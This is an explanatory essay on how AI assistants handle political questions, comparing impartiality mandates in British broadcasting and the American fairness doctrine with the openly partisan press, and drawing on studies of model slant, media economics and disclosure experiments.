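# Impartiality mandates and declared viewpoints for AI assistants

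## Impartial, partisan and undeclared: the choices open to an assistant

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers questions and carries out tasks for the public. Some of those questions are political, and the company that builds the assistant has to decide how it should handle them. Broadcasters and newspapers faced the same decision long ago. In many countries the law requires public broadcasters to treat political controversy impartially, while newspapers may openly take a side.

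Suppose a user asks whether the death penalty should be kept. One assistant sets out both cases. Supporters say that some murders deserve death and that the threat of execution may prevent others, while opponents point to wrongful convictions and uneven sentencing. It adds that the evidence on deterrence is too weak to settle the matter. A second assistant states that it answers from a conservative perspective, then argues for keeping the penalty. A third gives the same argument word for word but omits that opening statement, so its user gets no warning that there is another side to look for.

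AI models differ in how they answer the same question about the death penalty. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a 2025 study that its author ran with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put the question to several models and asked a representative sample of Americans to judge the replies. The raters placed the reply from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, well to the left and the one from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right, and they rated the one from Google's Gemini neutral. These were default answers, given when the user has not asked for any particular perspective.

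A *slant* is a consistent tilt towards one side of a political dispute in what a source says, leaves out or emphasizes. One lopsided answer on the death penalty could be an accident, but the same lean across guns, taxes and immigration probably isn't. A slant doesn't require false statements. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists one-sided framing and selective evidence among the forms that bias takes even when each fact is correct. For example, an answer about the death penalty can mention both sides but give four paragraphs to wrongful convictions and one line to the families of victims.

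*Impartiality* means treating the sides of a controversy without favour, which does not require giving every claim equal space. Presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one is *false balance*. A *declared viewpoint* is a political perspective that a source openly states, so that its audience can take it into account. An *undeclared slant* is a political slant in a source that claims to be neutral or does not state its politics. It may be unintentional, as when a company wrongly believes that its assistant is even-handed.

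Impartiality and declared viewpoints can both give the public access to many views, the first through *internal pluralism*, where each outlet carries many views, and the second through *external pluralism*, where there are many outlets, each with its own view. In Germany, *Die Welt* is more conservative than the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and *die tageszeitung* is further left than both, so the press as a whole covers a wider range than any single paper. The first of the three death penalty answers applies internal pluralism within a single reply. The second makes sense as part of external pluralism, which requires that assistants with other views exist and that people consult them.

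A few openly partisan assistants exist. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested two from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, alongside five mainstream ones. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question on two political quizzes. Truth Search cited conservative outlets, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes. Brookings concedes that quizzes are a crude measure, but the result suggests that a source's slant can differ from its political branding.

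### What a source promises, and who enforces it

Arguments about neutral media often confuse what a source promises with who makes it keep the promise. A source may promise impartiality or a perspective, and either promise may be enforced by law, contract or custom, or not enforced at all.

The BBC promises impartiality, and its charter and the regulator Ofcom bind it to that promise. A British national newspaper such as the *Guardian* or the *Daily Telegraph* offers a perspective. No law dictates which one, but readers who buy the *Telegraph* for a conservative view of events would notice its absence. A typical American metropolitan daily promises impartiality in its news pages, though not in its opinion pages, and editors and professional norms enforce that promise instead of a regulator. This custom is newer than the newspapers themselves. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban dailies that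 covered politics advertised a tie to a party, according to research by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin that *AI's Political Architecture* cites.

| Source | What it promises | What enforces the promise |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Impartiality | Law |
| British national newspaper | A perspective | Custom, through its readers and owner |
| American metropolitan daily | Impartiality in news pages | Custom, through editors and professional norms |
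| ChatGPT, as the public uses it | Impartiality by default | Nobody outside the company |
| An assistant sold to the US government | Impartiality | Contract |
| Gab's Arya | A conservative perspective | Nobody outside the company |

ChatGPT's place in the table is based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to answer a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal by giving the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. On factual questions, it should follow the strongest evidence. It should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Deciding which questions belong in which group is itself political. The European Union's charter of rights forbids the death penalty,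 for example, so a European could object to an assistant that treats it as an open question.

The promise covers the assistant's default behaviour. The same document says the assistant should generally write an argument from any point on the opinion spectrum if a user requests one. If a student asks for a one-sided essay for a debating club, the result is not evidence of slant, because the student chose the side. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, so that the assistant does not drift towards a user's politics without saying so. It also commits the company never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

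These commitments are more specific than those many newspapers make. But OpenAI writes them, trains its models to meet them and publishes the tests of how well the models comply. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour. No outside body is responsible for hearing a complaint that ChatGPT was unfair about the death penalty and ordering a remedy. The row for government purchases reflects a 2025 executive order that limits federal buyers to models that show "ideological neutrality", which makes neutrality a contractual requirement for those purchases.

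The table shows what sources promise, and a source in any row can break its promise. An impartiality mandate is a binding rule that a source must not favour a side on controversial matters. Undeclared slant breaks that rule but can still occur.

### Where an assistant's slant comes from

A newspaper's slant usually comes from an owner, an editor or a newsroom that hires people who think alike, but an assistant's can enter at several stages, some of which nobody controls very closely.

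Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which yields a *base model*. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets behind three openly documented models. They had two other language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, and only about 5% of those in the datasets for base models took a political side. Among the documents that did, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The researchers then compared the positions in the text with those the models took on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. That is high, but it is based on only eight issues, and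 a correlation can't show that the text produced the models' positions.

In the next stage, *post-training*, the developer shapes how the model answers, using example conversations and judgements about which of two replies is better. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small base models with the post-trained versions released by the same companies. They gave each model short scenarios about two countries (for example, one shoots down the other's military aircraft after it strays over the border) and asked which country had acted more justifiably, then swapped the names. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, all three Western-made models had shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese-made ones had shifted in its favour. Qwen 2.5 went from near indifference to odds of about 18 to 1 for China.

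That result depends heavily on Qwen, the only model to end up clearly pro-China, and a split of at least six to one would arise by chance about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have preferences their test doesn't bring out. Their title is therefore stronger than the evidence for slant in general. Ceron and colleagues found political stances in most of the base models they examined, and the most lopsided of their six datasets was for post-training. A reasonable guess is that models absorb much of their slant on familiar domestic issues from pretraining text, and that post-training can then add to it, redirect it or create a new one.

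Post-training is also when an owner can intervene. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The next day, according to Brookings, a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings thinks further training is the most likely cause of Grok's political shifts.

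A *system prompt* is a cheaper way to give an assistant a viewpoint than training. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or another company that deploys the model, gives the assistant before the user's first message. The user normally doesn't see it. OpenAI lets companies that build products on its models set a viewpoint and keep their instructions confidential, in which case the assistant should decline to reveal them rather than lie. A slant introduced this way may be deliberate but undeclared to the user. The deploying company can also influence answers by restricting which outlets the assistant draws on in web searches, as Truth Search appears to do.

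Finally, an assistant's impartiality can depend on how the user words a question. OpenAI wrote about 500 test questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One version of the immigration question asks about the costs of an open border, and another about "racist border militarization". The company's models stayed close to its standard of objectivity on neutral and mildly slanted wording but fell moderately short of it on charged wording, with charged liberal questions having a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI graded its models with one of its own models, so the shortfalls may have been larger than it reported. Even so, the pattern makes it difficult to certify an assistant as impartial, because the same system can pass on one phrasing and fail on another.

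### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information depend heavily on the question asked. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from October 2026. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information about that year's elections. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll taken a few weeks earlier, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Ten percent had used it, or planned to, in deciding whom to vote for.

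More people use AI for politics outside elections. In September 2025, according to Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, 53% of American adults never used these models for that purpose, so nearly half did at least occasionally. For Britain, Ceron and colleagues cite research suggesting that around 13% of eligible voters may have used conversational AI to inform their electoral choices. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll of registered voters, which found that 15% planned to ask chatbots for political information and that a much larger share was likely to encounter it through AI summaries in search results.

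Records of actual use are rarer than surveys. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, roughly as much as home furnishing. That share rose by roughly a fifth in states that held primaries in May. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. An assistant that refused to tell people how to vote would therefore handle almost all of these conversations as before, and any slant that matters would be mostly in the explanations.

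### Trust, polarization and accountability

Three tests help in comparing an impartial source with an openly partisan one.

Trust is an obvious thing to measure, but it is easy to measure badly. A survey can establish how many people believe a source, but not whether they should, which depends on how accurate and fair the source is. Trust is deserved when it matches the source's reliability. The third assistant in the death penalty example might well get higher trust ratings than the second because it leaves out the label, even though it would deserve them less.

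Polarization can mean that people move apart on policy, or that they come to dislike and distrust the other party's supporters, which political scientists call *affective polarization*. The two don't always occur together. For example, a strongly argued case for abolishing the death penalty may change a reader's view of executions without making that reader think worse of people who support them.

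Accountability has two senses, which conflict often enough that they should be treated separately. A source can answer for its own errors, as when a newspaper prints a correction or a regulator rules against a broadcaster. It can also make powerful people answer for theirs. A newspaper that campaigns against the death penalty might obtain prison records of a botched execution that officials wanted to keep quiet, yet never correct its own inflated count of innocent people on death row. A cautious broadcaster might correct such an error within the hour but never ask for the records.

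## How an impartiality mandate works in broadcasting

British television channels may not take sides in politics, whoever owns them. GB News and Sky News are private companies, but they must be impartial just like the BBC. An Act of Parliament imposes this duty, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out the detailed rules in a code. A commercial channel that breaks the code breaches its licence.

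Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to set standards for programmes, including that news must be accurate and duly impartial. *Communications Act 2003, Section 320* (2003) extends the impartiality duty to any television programme about political or industrial controversy or current public policy. The company that runs the channel must also keep its own opinions on those matters off the air, except on broadcasting policy. Local radio has a lighter duty not to give undue prominence to particular people's views across its output as a whole.

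Broadcasting differs most from the press in its ban on the owner's opinions. For years Rupert Murdoch's *Sun* told its readers how to vote, while Sky News, in which Murdoch's company held a large stake, was not allowed to do the same.

### What "due" permits

Section Five of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines the "due" in "due impartiality" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so a channel does not have to give every view equal time. The balance required depends on the subject, the type of programme, what the audience is likely to expect and how clearly the channel has signalled its approach.

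The Code allows declared viewpoints outside the news. A presenter could spend half an hour arguing for the return of the death penalty, provided that the channel made clear this was a personal view and gave opponents an adequate hearing in that programme or in the series. Regular presenters may not use their slot to push their opinions so persistently that the channel stops being impartial.

The rules are stricter for major matters, which are generally those of national or international importance, such as an election or a war. Rule 5.11 requires impartiality "in each programme or in clearly linked and timely programmes". Rule 5.12 also requires the channel to include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight. A channel could broadcast the case for a large tax rise on Monday and the case against it on Thursday if it told Monday's viewers about Thursday's programme,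 but it could not rely on an unannounced reply six months later.

British courts have ruled on how far apart a broadcaster may place the two sides of an issue. The government's explanatory notes to the *Communications Act 2003* (2003) describe the television duty loosely, as balance "over all programmes included in the relevant service". RT, the Russian state channel, argued for an even looser standard after Ofcom found seven of its 2018 programmes in breach. It said Ofcom should take account of the dominant view in the rest of the British media, which RT's viewers would already know. According to the law firm Wiggin, RT also argued that its other programmes should count towards balance even if they had no explicit link to the offending ones. RT lost in 2020 and again on appeal in 2021. The judges held that the balance has to come from the broadcaster itself, in the same programme or in linked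 ones that it draws to viewers' attention. British law therefore does not accept external pluralism as a substitute for internal pluralism.

Politicians may host discussion programmes in Britain, but rule 5.3 stops them from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. The rule is hard to apply when an MP hosting a talk show breaks off to announce a verdict that has just come in. Ofcom treated two broadcasts of an MP's show on GB News as breaches, but the High Court quashed both findings (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*). Ofcom's *Consultation on change to broadcasting rules for 'politicians as presenters'* (2025) then proposed to bar politicians from presenting news in any type of programme. In October 2025 Ofcom decided to leave rule 5.3 unchanged and rewrite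 its guidance instead (RadioToday, *Ofcom updates guidance on politicians presenting news*). A year later ministers were still "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters (Mortimer, 2026, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*).

### One complaint, from broadcast to fine

On 12 February 2024, GB News broadcast a live, hour-long programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered questions from a studio audience. A general election was expected within the year. Ofcom received 547 complaints about the programme (Ofcom, 2024), but it can investigate after a single complaint or without any.

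Ofcom's staff first assess whether a complaint points to a possible breach of the Code, and most complaints go no further. Staff can check what was broadcast because licences require channels to keep recordings. In this case, Ofcom opened an investigation within three days of the broadcast, according to The Independent.

During an investigation, Ofcom tells the channel which rules are at issue, asks for its response and then publishes a reasoned decision. It published its decision on the GB News programme with Sunak on 20 May 2024. Because the programme concerned the government's record before an election, Ofcom treated it as a major matter and applied the stricter rules. Ofcom did not object to the format. Some of the audience's questions were critical, but the audience could not challenge Sunak's answers and the presenter barely did. Sunak also criticized the Labour Party, but nobody gave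 Labour's side, and GB News had not arranged a linked programme that could have included it.

Many cases end with a published finding of this kind. Ofcom considers a penalty only if a breach is serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless, and it does so in a separate process with its own panel. *Sanction 167(64) GB News Ltd* describes this process in one case. Ofcom sent GB News a preliminary view on 20 June 2024, gave it five extra weeks to reply, received its written arguments in August and heard from it in person in September. Ofcom could have fined the channel up to £250,000 or 5% of its qualifying revenue, whichever was greater. It imposed a fine of £100,000 and ordered the channel to broadcast a statement of the findings. Ofcom can also forbid a channel to repeat a programme and, if no lesser penalty is enough, revoke its licence.

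GB News had already challenged the breach finding in court, so Ofcom agreed not to enforce the penalty until the judges had ruled. The channel argued that the programme was meant to be the first in a series with different party leaders, and that Labour had put its appearance on hold once Ofcom announced the investigation. On 4 December 2026 the High Court rejected the challenge. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) quotes Mrs Justice Collins Rice: "There was no plan B." In her view, the channel should have found another way to put the opposing case. GB News is considering an appeal.

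The procedure gave the channel a thorough hearing but did very little for the people who had watched the programme. Almost 34 months passed between the broadcast and the judgment. The July 2024 election took place after Ofcom had published its finding but before any sanction. People who followed media regulation could have read the finding before voting, but GB News did not yet have to tell its own viewers about it.

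### The BBC's duty

The BBC's duty of impartiality comes from a Royal Charter, which runs until the end of 2027, and an agreement with the government, not from a broadcasting licence that Ofcom could revoke. The Charter makes impartial news and information the first of the BBC's public purposes. The BBC has to cover public affairs and be impartial about them, whereas a commercial channel could satisfy the impartiality rules by showing only films.

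Ofcom's *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards on BBC broadcasting services* (2017) apply both the section 319 standards and the Charter and agreement to BBC programmes. Complaints are also handled differently, because Ofcom will consider one only after the viewer has complained to the BBC, except in unusual circumstances. Ofcom has a separate procedure for complaints about the BBC's online material. Parliament has also provided for a *Tier 1 standards code*, with its own special impartiality requirements, for on-demand services that the government places in the top tier of regulation.

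### The American fairness doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, ran a looser system from 1949 to 1987. Its fairness doctrine required each station to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be aired. A station could take a side, which British law forbids, as long as its programming as a whole included the other side. The station also chose the speakers and the format.

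The fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues, so a station could not comply by staying silent. But the FCC enforced this duty only once, in 1976, against a West Virginia radio station that had neglected strip mining, a major issue in its area. Nearly all the doctrine's burden therefore fell on stations that did air controversy.

A stricter rule applied to personal attacks. If a speaker attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group while discussing a controversial issue, the station had a week to notify the target, provide a tape, script or summary, and offer time for a reply. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station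 refused.

The Supreme Court sided with Cook and the FCC in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, and two stations on the same frequency would interfere with each other, so the government had to choose who could broadcast. The justices reasoned that it could therefore require those it chose to share the channel with others, since the rights of viewers and listeners outweighed those of broadcasters. They dismissed the worry that stations would avoid controversy as speculative, but said they could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage.

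Five years later the Court refused to let a state impose a similar duty on newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for Florida's legislature when the *Miami Herald* published editorials against him. A Florida law gave candidates the right to reply in print, free of charge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the justices unanimously struck it down. They accepted that many cities had only one newspaper and that starting another was too expensive, but held that the government could not tell editors what to print. They also feared that editors would avoid political controversy if they had to give space to a reply every time they criticized a candidate. The Court had dismissed almost the same prediction about broadcasters in *Red Lion* (1969), which the *Tornillo* opinion does not mention.

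Under the two cases, whether an American impartiality duty is legal depends heavily on the medium. The physical scarcity of frequencies justified such a duty, but the economic scarcity of newspapers did not. Critics such as the economist Ronald Coase had objected since 1959 that every valuable resource is scarce, including newsprint, and that the government could have sold frequencies as it sells land. That objection has grown stronger as channels have multiplied, and an AI assistant does not need a frequency.

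### Did the doctrine silence stations?

The fairness doctrine could make it expensive for a station to air controversial issues. Under a 1963 FCC ruling, a station that sold time to one side of an issue had to give the other side free time if it could not find anyone to pay for the reply. The station might also have to hire lawyers to answer a complaint, and in the worst case it could lose its licence. A station that played only music avoided nearly all of these costs and risks.

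In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine was inhibiting coverage. Its report drew on more than 60 reported instances, along with testimony from journalists and station managers. The accounts are plausible, but many came from broadcasters who wanted the doctrine gone, as did the commission's leadership. Accounts of dropped coverage also don't show how often other stations aired replies only because they had to. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in August 1987, two months after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written it into law. The personal attack rule survived until 2000.

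Repeal of the Fairness Doctrine allowed a better test of its effects. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, tracked the formats of American radio stations from 1975 to 1995. The share of AM stations with an informational format rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995, though the increase on FM was much smaller. If the doctrine had been protecting discussion of public issues, news and talk should have declined after repeal.

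That is a very large change, but radio was also changing in other ways. Music listeners had been leaving AM for years because FM has better sound, so AM stations needed programming that didn't depend on sound quality. This explains why talk grew mostly on AM, but it explains the timing less well, because FM had overtaken AM in total listening by about 1979, almost a decade before the surge in talk. Satellite distribution fits the timing better. It let a small station carry a national host for very little money, and Rush Limbaugh's conservative programme went national in August 1988, a year after repeal.

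Satellites and repeal probably worked together. Stations would have taken a much bigger risk in buying a cheap national programme that argued one side for three hours a day if they'd had to find time for replies. But repeal alone can't have been enough, because broadcast television lost the doctrine on the same day and did not fill up with political argument. Hazlett and Sosa's evidence makes some chilling effect likely but doesn't establish its size.

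Their measure also counts the amount of talk, not its balance. Americans heard much more political talk on the radio after repeal, and most of it came from one side. The Center for American Progress and Free Press (2007), two groups critical of the industry, classified as conservative 91% of the weekday political talk on 257 news and talk stations belonging to the five largest commercial owners.

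British broadcasters have had less opportunity to avoid controversial subjects. The BBC's Charter requires it to cover public affairs, and the licences of ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 include quotas for news and current affairs. The American experience is therefore a warning mainly about mandates that make it burdensome to cover controversial subjects and let the source avoid them.

### False balance

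A mandate can also distort coverage by encouraging journalists to find an opponent for every claim. The best-known evidence comes from climate reporting. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) analysed 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations could explain it, which would have led readers to think that scientists were evenly split. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was the position of the great majority of climate scientists.

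No law required the four papers to balance the story. Their reporters did so out of professional habit, so abolishing impartiality mandates would not end false balance. The habit can also fade without a change in the law. McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined almost 5,000 newspaper articles from five countries, published between 2005 and 2019, and found that about 90% represented the scientific consensus accurately.

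The BBC, which does have a legal duty, made the same mistake. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body, and found that it gave too much attention to marginal opinions on climate change. The BBC still had the problem in August 2017, when an interviewer on Radio 4's *Today* programme did not challenge a claim by Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent climate sceptic, that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous ten years. Ofcom ruled the following April that the broadcast had breached its rule on accuracy.

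In guidance sent to its journalists in 2018, the BBC said they did not need to include people who denied climate change, just as a sports report would not include someone who denied that Manchester United had won on Saturday. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate would change or what governments should do about it.

The word "due" in "due impartiality" is meant to tie the attention a view receives to the subject, including the state of the evidence. A broadcaster can then report human-caused warming as a fact and still give opponents of a carbon tax a full hearing. This works only if the broadcaster correctly judges which questions the evidence has settled. That is easier for climate change than for whether the death penalty deters crime, where a channel that reported either answer as settled would be taking a side.

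## How a declared viewpoint works in the press

In 1870 an American who bought a city newspaper usually knew which party it supported. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) uses newspaper directories to trace the party ties of daily papers in 152 cities. The share of dailies covering politics that declared a party fell from 89% in 1870 to 38% in 1920. The fall is smaller if papers listed as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat" count as partisan, which puts the 1920 share at 60%.

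Politicians helped pay for the party press. Some papers got money directly from a party, while others depended on government printing contracts or public jobs for their editors. As secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson used State Department funds to pay Philip Freneau, who ran a newspaper that attacked Jefferson's opponents.

Gentzkow and colleagues attribute the decline of these papers mainly to economics. In their model, an owner who keeps an unwelcome story out of the paper gains something, such as a contract or personal satisfaction, but loses the readers who would have bought the paper for that story. Suppose the story would attract 5,000 extra readers, each worth a cent in profit. Printing it would earn $50, so an owner who would lose $80 in political favours leaves it out. If the city grows and the story would attract 10,000 extra readers, printing it would earn $100, so the same owner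 runs it.

US daily newspaper circulation rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920, and newsprint prices fell by about 80% between 1870 and 1910. Independent papers gained more ground in cities that grew faster. But the researchers estimate that population growth accounts for only about a third of the increase in the independents' share of circulation, and paper prices, advertising and competition were all changing at the same time. Historians also disagree about when the shift happened. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* cites one who considered independent journalism well established by the mid-1880s and others who place the change later.

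A newspaper that dropped its party label could remain slanted. Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge that many nominally independent papers were extremely biased on occasion. Their readers lacked the warning that a party label had given readers in 1870.

British national newspapers still take sides openly. Before the 2024 general election, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail* backed the Conservatives, the *Daily Mirror* backed Labour, and the *Sun* endorsed Labour the day before the vote. The code most of them follow allows them to campaign, provided they are accurate and distinguish comment from fact. None prints a party's name under its title, so readers learn its politics from its editorials and reputation. Readers seem to manage this, since YouGov found after the 2017 election that 79% of *Telegraph* readers had voted Conservative and 73% of *Guardian* readers had voted Labour.

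### What a reader can do with a label

A simple statistical model shows how much a label can help. In the model, a report is the sum of the truth, the paper's slant and ordinary reporting error.

Suppose a town is considering a hotel tax, and a reader wants to know how many jobs it would eliminate. The reader's guess is 10, with a variance of 4, so such guesses are typically off by about 2 jobs. A business-friendly newspaper reports 15. Its reporting error has a variance of 1, and the reader knows that the newspaper adds 2 to figures of this kind.

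The reader first subtracts the slant, which leaves 13, and then decides how far to move from 10 towards 13. The best weight for the corrected report is the variance of the reader's guess divided by the sum of the guess's and the report's variances, or 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4. Its variance is 4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.8, so the report has removed four-fifths of the reader's uncertainty.

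Now suppose the paper doesn't declare its politics. The reader thinks papers add 2 on average, but this one might add more or lean the other way, so the slant has a variance of 3. The weight falls to 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5, and the estimate moves only to 11.5. The remaining variance is 2, so the same report has removed only half of the uncertainty.

| What the reader knows about the slant | Weight given to the report | Average squared error afterwards |
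|---|---|---|
| Its exact size, including zero | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Its rough size (variance 1) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Only the average for all papers (variance 3) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Nothing, and the reader wrongly assumes there is none | 0.8 | 5.28 |

A known slant does no harm in this model, however large, because the reader can subtract 20 as easily as 2. But a label has no advantage over real impartiality, which also leaves a variance of 0.8. Most real labels belong in the second row, since "conservative" gives the direction of a slant but only a vague idea of its size. The last row shows an undeclared slant in a paper that readers believe is neutral. With these numbers, they would have done better not to read it, because their own guesses had an average squared error of only 4.

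### Facts that a reader can't recover

Newspapers often slant a story by leaving facts out, and readers can't correct for a missing fact by subtracting a fixed amount of bias. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, imagine two reports on a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One has a headline about growing fears of recession. It gives the new rate and quotes a gloomy economist, but omits the old rate, so readers can't see how small the change was. The other announces a turnaround, quotes a cheerful stock market strategist, and mentions the rise of 0.2 points but not the level.

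A reader who knows that the first paper dislikes the government can discount its pessimism but still can't work out that unemployment used to be 6.1%. If a paper openly supports the death penalty and doesn't report an innocent prisoner's release, its readers may suspect that it leaves out such cases but still never learn about this one. American party papers also left out stories about scandals on their own side.

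Readers can correct for a paper's slant by also reading a paper from the other side. Mullainathan and Shleifer model the news as a string of favourable and unfavourable facts, and each paper leaves out some that don't suit it. If one paper leaves out only favourable facts and the other only unfavourable ones, a person who reads both gets all the facts. Two papers with the same slant are much less useful together, because in the model the more extreme one prints nothing that the milder one leaves out. Reading both sides also doesn't reveal facts that neither paper prints, perhaps because they embarrass both parties.

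In 1870, a quarter of large American cities with a daily paper had papers from only one party. Another 53% had both Republican and Democratic papers but no independent one, so residents had to buy two papers to get both sides.

### When competition informs and when it sorts

Mullainathan and Shleifer show that whether competition punishes a slanted newspaper depends on what readers want. If readers want only accurate information, even a monopolist has no reason to slant the news. But if they also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, a newspaper can profit by slanting its reports towards those beliefs.

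When nearly all readers share a belief, a second newspaper makes the news cheaper but no more accurate. Both papers cater to the same prejudice, such as hostility to a foreign country or to an unpopular group of defendants. When readers disagree, a single paper that wants to sell to everyone aims for the middle, but two competing papers move apart. In a model where readers' beliefs run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, the two papers cater to positions at −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's. They move apart because distinct audiences let them charge more, whereas similar papers have to compete on price.

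Competition then gives people who read one paper more slanted news than before, while people who read both can combine them and recover what each left out. External pluralism therefore informs only the people who read both, and sorts the rest into separate audiences.

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) are more optimistic about competition, although their model also produces slant. Readers in the model want the truth but can't tell which newspapers are good at finding it, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports seem plausible.

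It can be rational for readers to trust a paper more when it confirms what they already believe. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a minister is honest and thinks a paper is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). If the paper reports that the minister is honest, the reader's confidence that it is excellent rises from 50% to about 59%. If it reports that the minister is corrupt, that confidence falls to about 31%. An editor who wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to tell readers what they already expect.

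In this model, newspapers slant their coverage less when readers can find out who was right. Readers learn the next morning if a newspaper predicted the wrong election winner, but they may never learn that it misjudged the effect of a tax. Competition can help because an independent rival may print the evidence that exposes an error. It can't help readers who value agreement above accuracy or who never see the rival.

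The two models disagree about why readers reward agreement. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the slant of American dailies by how often they used phrases favoured by Republicans or Democrats in Congress, such as "death tax" or "estate tax". Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation between papers, far more than the owner's identity did. Such evidence can't settle which model is right, because it fits both a desire for confirmation and an honest search for reliable papers by people who start from different beliefs.

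### Advisers who know that their audience has been warned

The hotel tax calculation assumed that a paper's slant stays the same once the paper declares it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested a similar assumption about financial conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title contains the full figures.

The experiment involved 147 students, who either estimated the value of jars of coins or advised the people making the estimates. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimate was too high. Half of the groups with this conflict saw a notice in large type under the advice, explaining how the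 adviser was paid.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers inflated their figures because they expected estimators to discount them, and that some felt freer to mislead people who had been warned, an effect called *moral licensing*. Estimators moved further from the advice after a disclosure, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4.

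It is less certain that the estimators were harmed than that the advisers exaggerated. Students tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes brought their estimates closer to the truth. The disclosure group's average estimate was almost exactly right, and the group's larger errors came from some guesses being too high and others too low.

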